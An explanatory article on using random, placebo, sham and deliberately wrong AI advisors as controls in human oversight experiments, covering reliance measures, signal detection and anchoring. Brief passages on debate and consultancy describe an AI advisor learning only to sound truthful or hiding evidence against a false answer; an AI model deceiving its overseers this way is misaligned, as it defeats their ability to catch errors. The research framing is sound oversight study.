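# Sham and Placebo AI Advisors as Controls in Human Oversight Experiments

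## What a human oversight experiment tests

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. Examples include a doctor reviewing a diagnosis suggested by software and a caseworker signing off on a machine's recommendation about a benefit claim. In oversight experiments, participants do this kind of work under controlled conditions, deciding a series of cases after seeing an AI system's answer to each one. The researchers already know the right answers, so they can count how often participants reach them.

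That count is hard to interpret on its own. Someone who reaches the right answer with an AI's help may have checked the AI's work, already known the answer, or accepted what the AI said without checking. Researchers can separate these possibilities by replacing the real system with one that is random, inert, deliberately flawed or instructed to argue for the wrong answer, and seeing how people's decisions change.

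The overseer, or judge, is the person who sees the advice and makes the final decision. In some experiments, a weaker AI model takes this role. The advisor is the AI system, real or simulated, whose answer or argument the overseer sees.

### What oversight is for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission text, consolidated to July 2026) requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux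 and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming that bias in a statute.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 14 requires that overseers be in a position to catch mistakes, but it does not set a rate at which they must catch them or specify how to show that they do.

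In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive four conditions for effective oversight from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power (such as a working stop button), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Most experiments more or less grant every condition except epistemic access. Participants can always reject the advice, they are awake and free to choose, and they presumably want to do well, but it is uncertain whether they can tell that a particular answer is wrong.

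Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) also argue, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person is present.

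### The standard experiment

The usual way to study this comes from psychology, where researchers call it the judge-advisor system and date it to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The judge answers, sees advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the procedure with AI advice, and one of its trials runs like this:

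1. The participant reads a profile of a person.
2. The participant makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's prediction appears with an explanation in plain language. The participant has to pick out the features that the explanation highlighted, which shows that they read it.
4. The participant makes a final prediction and rates their confidence again.

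The first answer gives researchers something to compare with. If it differs from the advice and the final answer matches the advice, the participant has switched. Where the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130. The weight of advice is 30/100, or 0.3. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it entirely.

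These measures capture reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and people may follow a system more or less than their trust in it would suggest. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat overreliance as a behaviour, giving the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

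But reliance alone doesn't show whether the person was right to rely. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that try to measure *appropriate* reliance, which they define, following earlier work, as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference. They left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching. Someone who follows a highly accurate system in every case, which Raees and Papangelis call mere compliance, will score well on all three measures.

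Of the 22 studies, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people gave their own judgment first and then made a decision with advice. The first answer is an imperfect record of what someone knows, though, because people who know that advice is coming may offer a rough guess and save their effort for the second attempt. An experimenter would then underestimate their prior knowledge and give the advice too much credit.

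### When the advisor knows more than the judge

AI safety researchers run a version of the same experiment because they worry about systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described this problem early on and called it scalable oversight. Ideally, developers would train a system on how happy a user would be after spending hours examining the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers use substitutes that are quicker to check, such as whether a cleaning robot has left any visible dirt on the floor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, even as they reach and pass roughly human-level performance.

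Sandwiching is a way to study this with current systems. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts, and ask the participants to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Experts take part only at the end, to grade the result. Bowman and colleagues credit the design to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, find that a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell anticipated it.

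*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a method of oversight. Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a comparison condition for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single advisor argues to the judge for one of two answers, which the experimenters assign at random, so the advisor defends the correct answer half the time. In open consultancy, a variant that Recchia and colleagues trace to Roger (2024), the advisor chooses which answer to defend.

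Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model that cannot convince raters with the truth may learn only to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy of sorts. As in the judge-advisor procedure, Michael and colleagues' judges stated how likely they thought each answer was before they heard any argument and again at the end.

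### Three ways to be right

In an invented case, a junior doctor has to decide whether a patient with diabetes should keep taking a drug. The drug is unsafe for people whose kidneys work poorly, and the patient's latest kidney test is below the safe limit. The AI advisor recommends stopping the drug, and the doctor correctly stops it.

The doctor may have acted on prior knowledge, meaning that she remembered the rule from medical school, had seen the test, and would have stopped the drug without an advisor.

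Or she has no idea whether to stop the drug, and stops it because the advisor recommended it. This is deference, which means adopting an answer because the advisor gave it, whether or not it is right.

Alternatively, she may not know the rule but check the advice. She looks up the safe limit, compares it with the number in the patient's file, and finds that the recommendation is correct. She would have rejected it otherwise. This is error detection, which means rejecting advice more often when it is wrong than when it is right, because of something the person found in the case or the advice.

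All three doctors are recorded as giving a correct final answer that agrees with the AI. If the advisor instead recommends continuing the drug and cites a kidney test from two years ago, the deferring doctor continues it. The checking doctor notices the date, finds the newer test and stops the drug. The doctor who already knew also stops it, but she had given that answer before seeing the advice. The experiment therefore needs wrong advice to expose deference, and an answer recorded before the advice to help distinguish prior knowledge from checking.

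Another option is to remove prior knowledge. Michael and colleagues asked judges about fictional stories that the judges had not read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is also designed to exclude judges who already know the answer, so that any gain in accuracy comes from the debate. Removing prior knowledge does not prevent deference, and probably makes it more tempting, since a judge who knows nothing has little else to rely on.

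### Why the advisor's quality matters

The three explanations can predict identical scores with one advisor and very different scores with another. The figures below are invented. Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting the advice means choosing the other.

| How the overseer decides | Advisor right 70% of the time | Advisor right 95% of the time | Advisor right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
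| Knows 40% of the answers, guesses the rest, ignores the advisor | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts every answer | 70% | 95% | 50% |
| Rejects 35% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice | 70% | 82.5% | 60% |

With the 70% advisor, accuracy does not distinguish these overseers. With the 95% advisor, the overseer who never checks anything is the most accurate, because accepting every answer gives the overseer the advisor's own accuracy (the deference baseline). The last column represents a misleading advisor that argues for the wrong answer half the time. With this advisor, the deferring overseer does no better than a coin flip, while the one who checks, though not very well, still gains some accuracy by checking.

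The table relies on two assumptions that favor two of these overseers. The first is that people know just as much about the questions when the advisor is more capable, but the worry about more capable systems is that they will work on questions their overseers can't answer. An overseer who knows none of the answers and ignores the advice gets 50% in every column. The second assumption is that checking works equally well against every advisor. A stronger system's mistakes are probably harder to spot, and an advisor arguing for a false answer has reason to hide the evidence against it.

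People also mix strategies. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple mix in which overseers answer when they know and defer when they don't. Suppose the overseer who knows 40% of the answers does this with the 70% advisor, and that the advisor is equally accurate on the questions the overseer doesn't know. The pair scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, which beats both the overseer alone and the advisor alone, each at 70%. This looks like successful teamwork, but the overseer has not evaluated any arguments. On questions beyond what the overseer knows, the pair is only as accurate as the advisor, so this kind of success doesn't carry over to supervising systems more capable than their overseers.

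### Four kinds of control advisor

Drug trials compare a medicine with a pill that looks the same and does nothing, because patients may improve for reasons unrelated to the medicine. Oversight experiments can borrow the idea in four ways:

- A random advisor gives answers unrelated to the truth, which shows how far people will follow advice that carries no information.
- A placebo advisor contributes nothing to the task, although participants believe that it is helping, which isolates the effect of the belief.
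- A sham advisor looks and behaves like the real system but lacks its useful part, which shows whether that part was doing the work.
- A deliberately wrong advisor makes mistakes that the experimenters chose, either errors planted in otherwise normal advice or arguments for an assigned side, as in consultancy.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a deliberately wrong advisor of this sort, an Unhelpful assistant, alongside a Helpful and a Mixed one. If an advisor is always wrong, a person who rejects all its advice out of distrust would score perfectly on two-answer questions without noticing a single error. Experimenters therefore have to include correct advice too, and count how often people reject it.

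## Measuring error detection apart from willingness to accept advice

If an experiment mixes right and wrong advice and records people's answers before and after they see it, researchers can classify each decision by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. This gives eight possible combinations. Most measures of reliance are ratios between the counts of some of these combinations, and they differ mainly in which combinations they leave out.

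### The eight outcomes

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a large-language-model system that retrieves and cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

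The table below sorts their 736 decisions. All eight counts follow from the totals and subgroup figures that Chanda and colleagues report.

| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
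| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

In 467 cases, the physician's first answer was right, CORA agreed, and the physician kept it. These cases make up 77% of all the right final answers, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

Researchers disagree about how to label the rest. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes three schemes. The traditional scheme ignores the first answer, so it counts people as over-relying whenever they end up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they had already chosen it on their own. The "appropriateness of reliance" scheme uses only the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. The "technology dominance" scheme names all eight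 outcomes and compares some of them using odds ratios. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional scheme, ten the appropriateness scheme and two the dominance scheme. "Over-reliance" therefore often refers to different quantities in different papers.

### Four common measures

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out four measures side by side:

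agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

switch fraction = switches to the advice / cases where the first answer differed from the advice

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

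The agreement fraction is the easiest measure to compute, since people don't have to answer before seeing the advice, but it is the least informative. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 answers. The agreement fraction is 70% whichever answers the person accepts, but their score is 100% if they reject the three wrong answers and 40% if they reject three right ones.

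Accuracy alone doesn't show how well people detect an AI's errors. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% for people using the same AI. With the first, people accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them correct. With the second, they accept 90% and wrongly reject the rest. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would rate the explanations as equally good, though people given the second one never caught an error.

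The switch fraction is the yes-or-no counterpart of the weight of advice. It excludes cases in which the person already agreed with the AI, but it still mixes right and wrong advice. Not counting the 44 cases in which both were wrong, the physicians disagreed with CORA 219 times and switched about 127 times, or 58%, assuming that those who gave up a right answer took CORA's instead. Whether 58% is a good figure depends on how many of those switches were from a wrong answer to a right one.

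*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed RAIR and RSR to answer that question. The physicians' RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3%, and their RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%. Neither number means much alone, because someone who always switches to the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100%, and someone who never switches has an RSR of 100%.

RAIR and RSR are much more useful together, because their sum has a simple benchmark of 100%. A person who switches in 30% of disagreements, whether or not the advice is right, has an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. Any other rate of indiscriminate switching also gives a sum of 100%, so only a higher sum suggests that the person is telling right advice from wrong. The physicians' figures add up to 129%.

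Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, which introduced the measures, looks weaker by this test. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Among people who got advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to 101.5%. People mostly kept their first answers, switching 29.6% of the time when the advice was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell only slightly, to 69.5%, so the explanations may have helped people tell right advice from wrong a little better.

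Both measures also leave out some outcomes that matter for oversight. In six of the 23 cases where a physician abandoned a right answer, CORA had given the same right answer, and neither RAIR nor RSR counts these reversals. A bigger omission is the 44 decisions in which the physician's first answer and CORA's advice were both wrong, none of which ended in a right answer. RSR covers only people who already had the right answer when they received wrong advice, so it measures resistance to being misled. It leaves out wrong advice on questions that overseers can't answer themselves, which is the main concern with highly capable AI.

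### Treating an AI error as a signal

Langer and colleagues propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise when they are uncertain. The signal is an AI error, which the overseer reports by rejecting the advice. Rejecting wrong advice is a hit, and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. If the errors are unfair outputs, researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits.

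In the standard version of the theory, each piece of advice looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong advice looks more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The overseer rejects whatever exceeds some threshold of suspicion. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of advice, and the curves are equally wide, two numbers describe the overseer completely:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

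c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and is 0 for someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. An overseer with a high c needs strong evidence to reject advice, while one with a negative c rejects it readily.

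Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 items, and an overseer rejects 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. The hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and c is 0. The overseer correctly rejects 16 answers and correctly accepts 64, for an accuracy of 80%, the same as someone who accepts everything without reading it.

| Overseer | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct verdicts if 20% of advice is wrong | Correct verdicts if 50% of advice is wrong |
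|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each answer | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

Making half of the items wrong separates the two overseers by 30 points, although neither has changed how they work.

The overseer who checks could also score higher on the original items without getting better at spotting errors. By raising the threshold and rejecting only the most suspicious answers, they could reach about 86%, but they would catch only about half of the wrong answers instead of 80%. An experiment that pays people per correct decision gives them a reason to do this. In a hospital it might be a bad choice, because a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

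d′ is undefined for an overseer who accepts everything, because both rates are 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually adjust the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, an overseer who accepts all of 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones has a hit rate of 0.5/21 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/81. That gives a d′ of about 0.52, which is entirely an artefact of the unequal numbers. With 50 of each, the corrected d′ is 0, as it should be.

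### What a positive d′ leaves open

An overseer can have a high d′ without examining the advice at all. For example, the overseer described earlier ignores the advisor and scores 70% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest. If the advisor's mistakes are unrelated to what the overseer knows, the overseer rejects 70% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice. This gives a d′ of about 1.05, which comes entirely from prior knowledge.

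Researchers can reduce this problem by using only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed. The hit rate is then RSR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RAIR. By this method the physicians had a d′ of 0.74 and a c of almost exactly 0. The people judging hotel reviews had a d′ of 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. (These values come from group averages, which may differ from the average of individual people's values.)

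A person could achieve a positive d′ by relying on confidence in their own answers, without checking the AI's reasoning. When there are only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so judging whether the advice is wrong is the same task as judging whether one's own answer is right. A person who keeps the answers they feel sure of and gives up the others could therefore do fairly well. Researchers can test for this by collecting confidence ratings before the advice appears and comparing cases in which people started out equally sure.

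### Did the citations change d′ or c?

When physicians in the study judged that at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer, they were much more likely to adopt right advice and much less likely to resist wrong advice. The first two columns of figures below are from Chanda and colleagues, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
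|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 17/50 (34.0%) | 23/25 (92.0%) | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| At least one supports it | 93/121 (76.9%) | 8/23 (34.8%) | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The criterion c clearly changes, moving by about 1.5 from a strong tendency to reject CORA's answer to a fairly strong tendency to accept it. Sensitivity (d′) also looks lower with supportive citations, by 0.65, but there are too few decisions to be sure. If all the decisions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.5 for the difference in d′ and about 0.25 for the difference in c.

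The citations helped indicate whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Accepting advice more readily when the evidence looks good is therefore sensible, and doesn't show that the physicians were simply gullible. It can improve discrimination across the whole set of questions, even though it appears as a change in c when researchers split the questions by citation support.

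The citation judgments might account for most of the physicians' success. A rule that accepts CORA's answer whenever the physician found a supporting citation, and rejects it otherwise, has a d′ of 0.60 on the same 219 disagreements, compared with 0.74 for the physicians themselves. The physicians apparently had little other evidence to use, so when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

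This interpretation is tentative. The study didn't experimentally vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Although the instructions told them to judge support separately from correctness, physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations and no group that reconsidered its first answers without CORA, so it can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations, or even from CORA. CORA itself was right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it.

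### Other uses of signal detection in 2026

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63, meaning that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to change their minds.

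Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as a hit, whereas in the formulas above a hit is rejecting wrong advice. This makes no difference to d′ but reverses the sign of c, so a reader comparing papers has to check which convention each uses. For four of the ten datasets, they also had to estimate the rates by comparing people who got advice with others who didn't, because the original researchers had not recorded first answers.

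Their model expresses final accuracy in terms of the same quantities. If the person alone is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, their errors are independent, and people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then for two-answer questions:

final accuracy = pq + p(1 − q) × RSR + (1 − p)q × RAIR

The formula shows why c and d′ need different remedies. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51% of the time. The AI was more likely to be right in nearly all disagreements, so people could have become much more accurate just by accepting more advice. In a dataset on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Accepting more or less advice overall would have helped little there, and people needed to get better at telling which advice was wrong.

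Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to look for changes that don't show up in accuracy. In their experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got help exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations had a lower criterion (c) than those without help, by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation. People with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

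The signal in Benk and Miller's analysis is the presence of a theme, so a lower c means that people needed less evidence to say a theme was there. This result doesn't show how readily they accepted a wrong recommendation, so it isn't evidence about catching AI errors. To get that evidence, researchers would have to sort the same trials by whether the AI was right and count how often people went against it.

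### How much each kind of mistake costs

A poor criterion and poor sensitivity both cost accuracy, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to work out how much each contributes. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is close to the switch fraction. They then compare the person's score with three others:

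- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first answer, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and makes the best possible use of them.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it is caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, and it is caused by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources.

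In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-answer questions. On the 50 questions where the evidence favours the AI, it is right 45 times. On the other 50, it is right 15 times. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. Following it only on the first 50 gives 45 + 35 = 80, which is the benchmark. Suppose the person follows the AI 70 times, on 40 of the questions where the evidence favours it and 30 of the others, and gets 60 right. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the AI 70 times would get 72. The reliance loss is (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4 and the discrimination loss is (72 − 60)/20 = 0.6, which add up to 1, so the person does no better than the baseline.

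Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to be more sceptical would therefore have helped little, since they would probably have rejected more right answers along with the wrong ones.

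A reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting their answers. An experiment with so little room for improvement can't show whether people are able to improve on the AI.

The method depends on estimating what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, which is hard when every case is a unique text. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate, which assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known every pattern in the data. This probably makes people's discrimination look worse than it was, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

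### Why experimenters need to choose which answers are wrong

All of these measures compare how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. If the errors are the AI's own, people get correct and incorrect advice on different questions, and the questions an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too.

In the physician study, the physicians' answers before seeing any advice were right in 473 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (73%), but in only 48 of the 92 where it was wrong (52%). Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the AI and the first person. The second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and in 47% of those where it was wrong.

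The people who answered without advice also make a useful comparison group. Scoring each of their answers as an acceptance or rejection of the AI's answer gives a d′ of about 0.48, slightly higher than the 0.43 for people who received the advice. The modest sensitivity in these datasets can therefore be explained by people's ability to answer the questions on their own, without assuming that anyone detected a flaw in the advice.

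Question difficulty can distort d′ in either direction. A person who distrusts the AI whenever a question feels hard will reject wrong advice more often than right advice, because the AI errs more often on those questions. They will appear to detect errors without having found any. Relying more on the AI for these questions has the opposite effect, making a person appear worse at detection than they are.

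Balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't solve this. Schemmer and colleagues balanced them by selecting reviews that their classifier had actually got right or wrong, so the two sets of reviews could still differ in difficulty. A study by He and colleagues came closer because the researchers set the advice themselves, with four right answers and two misleading ones in every batch of six logic questions.

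The full solution is to randomize, for each question, which participants see right advice and which see wrong advice. Apart from chance, any difference in how often the two groups reject the advice must then come from the advice itself. Chanda and colleagues recommend extending this to citations by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only concern the same topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

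Assigning errors makes an experiment less realistic. Mistakes written by an experimenter may be easier or harder to notice than the system's own, and people who see errors in half of their cases will probably be more alert than people who rarely see them.

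## Advice with no information: random numbers and placebo systems

Some of what people do after seeing advice has nothing to do with its quality. They may shift their answers toward a number simply because they saw it, or work differently because they think a machine is helping. Researchers can measure these effects with advisors that provide no information. A random advisor gives a definite answer, such as 80, while a placebo advisor gives none.

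### How far people move toward advice

Most experiments on useless advice ask for numerical estimates and report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 40 points, so the weight is 0.25.

Whether 0.25 is too much depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the judge's errors and the advisor's errors are unrelated and average out to zero, and let s be the typical size (standard deviation) of each one's errors. The weight that makes the average squared error smallest is then:

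best weight = s²(judge) / [s²(judge) + s²(advisor)]

An advisor as accurate as the judge deserves a weight of 0.5, while one whose errors are typically three times as large deserves 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. People usually give advice less weight than it deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists several possible reasons, including that judges know the reasoning behind their own estimate but not the advisor's.

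The weight of advice becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who says 78, sees 80 and then revises to 70 has a weight of −8/2, or −4. Researchers therefore cap extreme values, usually at −1 and 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the cap at 5 because people's final confidence is sometimes higher than the confidence given in the advice.

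*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave advice less weight when it was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. Random numbers will often be further from a person's first estimate than real advice would be. People could therefore give random advice less weight because of its distance, even if nobody noticed that it was useless.

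### Moving toward useless numbers

By the formula above, advice with no validity should get a weight of about zero. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges systematically moved their estimates toward advice they had been told was useless.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt concluded that the advice worked as an anchor, a number that draws a person's estimate toward it because the person has just considered it. The judges could also have given the advice a little weight on purpose, in case it was worth something, but the shift remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use. The remaining shift didn't depend on the quality of the advice, whereas judges who were responding to its quality should have moved further toward better advice.

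The classic demonstration of anchoring is Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, which Collins (2025) describes in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* They spun a wheel of numbers from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked participants whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. People who saw 10 then estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The 20-point difference between the estimates was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

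In his dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), Schultze gave judges numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random and described them as having no validity. Judges again gave the numbers some weight. He found evidence for two causes. Judges partly misperceived the numbers as valid, and they also seem to have tested whether the number could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. For example, someone guessing a tower's height who sees "80 metres" may ask whether it could be that tall, remember that it is visible from across town, and raise their estimate.

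Crediting the numbers to a computer also helps rule out a social explanation for why people give poor advice some token weight. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes earlier suggestions that people do this because advisors may take offence and stop helping, or because ignoring an expert breaks a social norm. Neither reason applies naturally to a random number generator.

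Telling people that information is invalid may not stop them from using it. Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter (*Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm*) asked 159 people to estimate the cost of building a house from price quotations, some of them invalid. Participants tried to take in the invalid quotations and correct for them later, although they could have left them out. Correcting is harder because people must know how much the invalid quotations have already influenced them.

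All these experiments used numerical estimates, which people can move part of the way toward a suggested answer. In most oversight experiments, people accept or reject an answer, so a slight influence may have no visible effect unless they were already undecided. We therefore have less reason to expect anchoring to matter in those experiments, although a random advisor can still test for it.

### Is it a mistake to follow an anchor?

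Collins thinks anchoring is better understood as a heuristic, a shortcut that often works and sometimes backfires, than as a bias. Someone making an offer on a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust. He also cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be the best available method when you account for the effort of further thinking.

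Collins's main example is a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters said the AI was 85% accurate, but in the main task of the second of two experiments it was right only about 60% of the time. Unaided participants did better than those with AI on the cases the AI got wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that participants could have avoided this loss only by ignoring an advisor they had good reason to trust. Participants with the AI also did much better than unaided participants on the cases it got right. Every experimental condition that made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations also made them less likely to follow right ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion (c) with little or no gain in sensitivity (d′).

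Collins is probably right about experiments that present bad advice as good. His argument is weaker when the experimenter tells participants that a number is useless, because they then have no claim of accuracy to rely on. But participants may not believe the experimenter, and some suspicion would be reasonable because deception is common in research on people and AI. A habit of taking numbers seriously may also do little harm in ordinary life, where few numbers are random.

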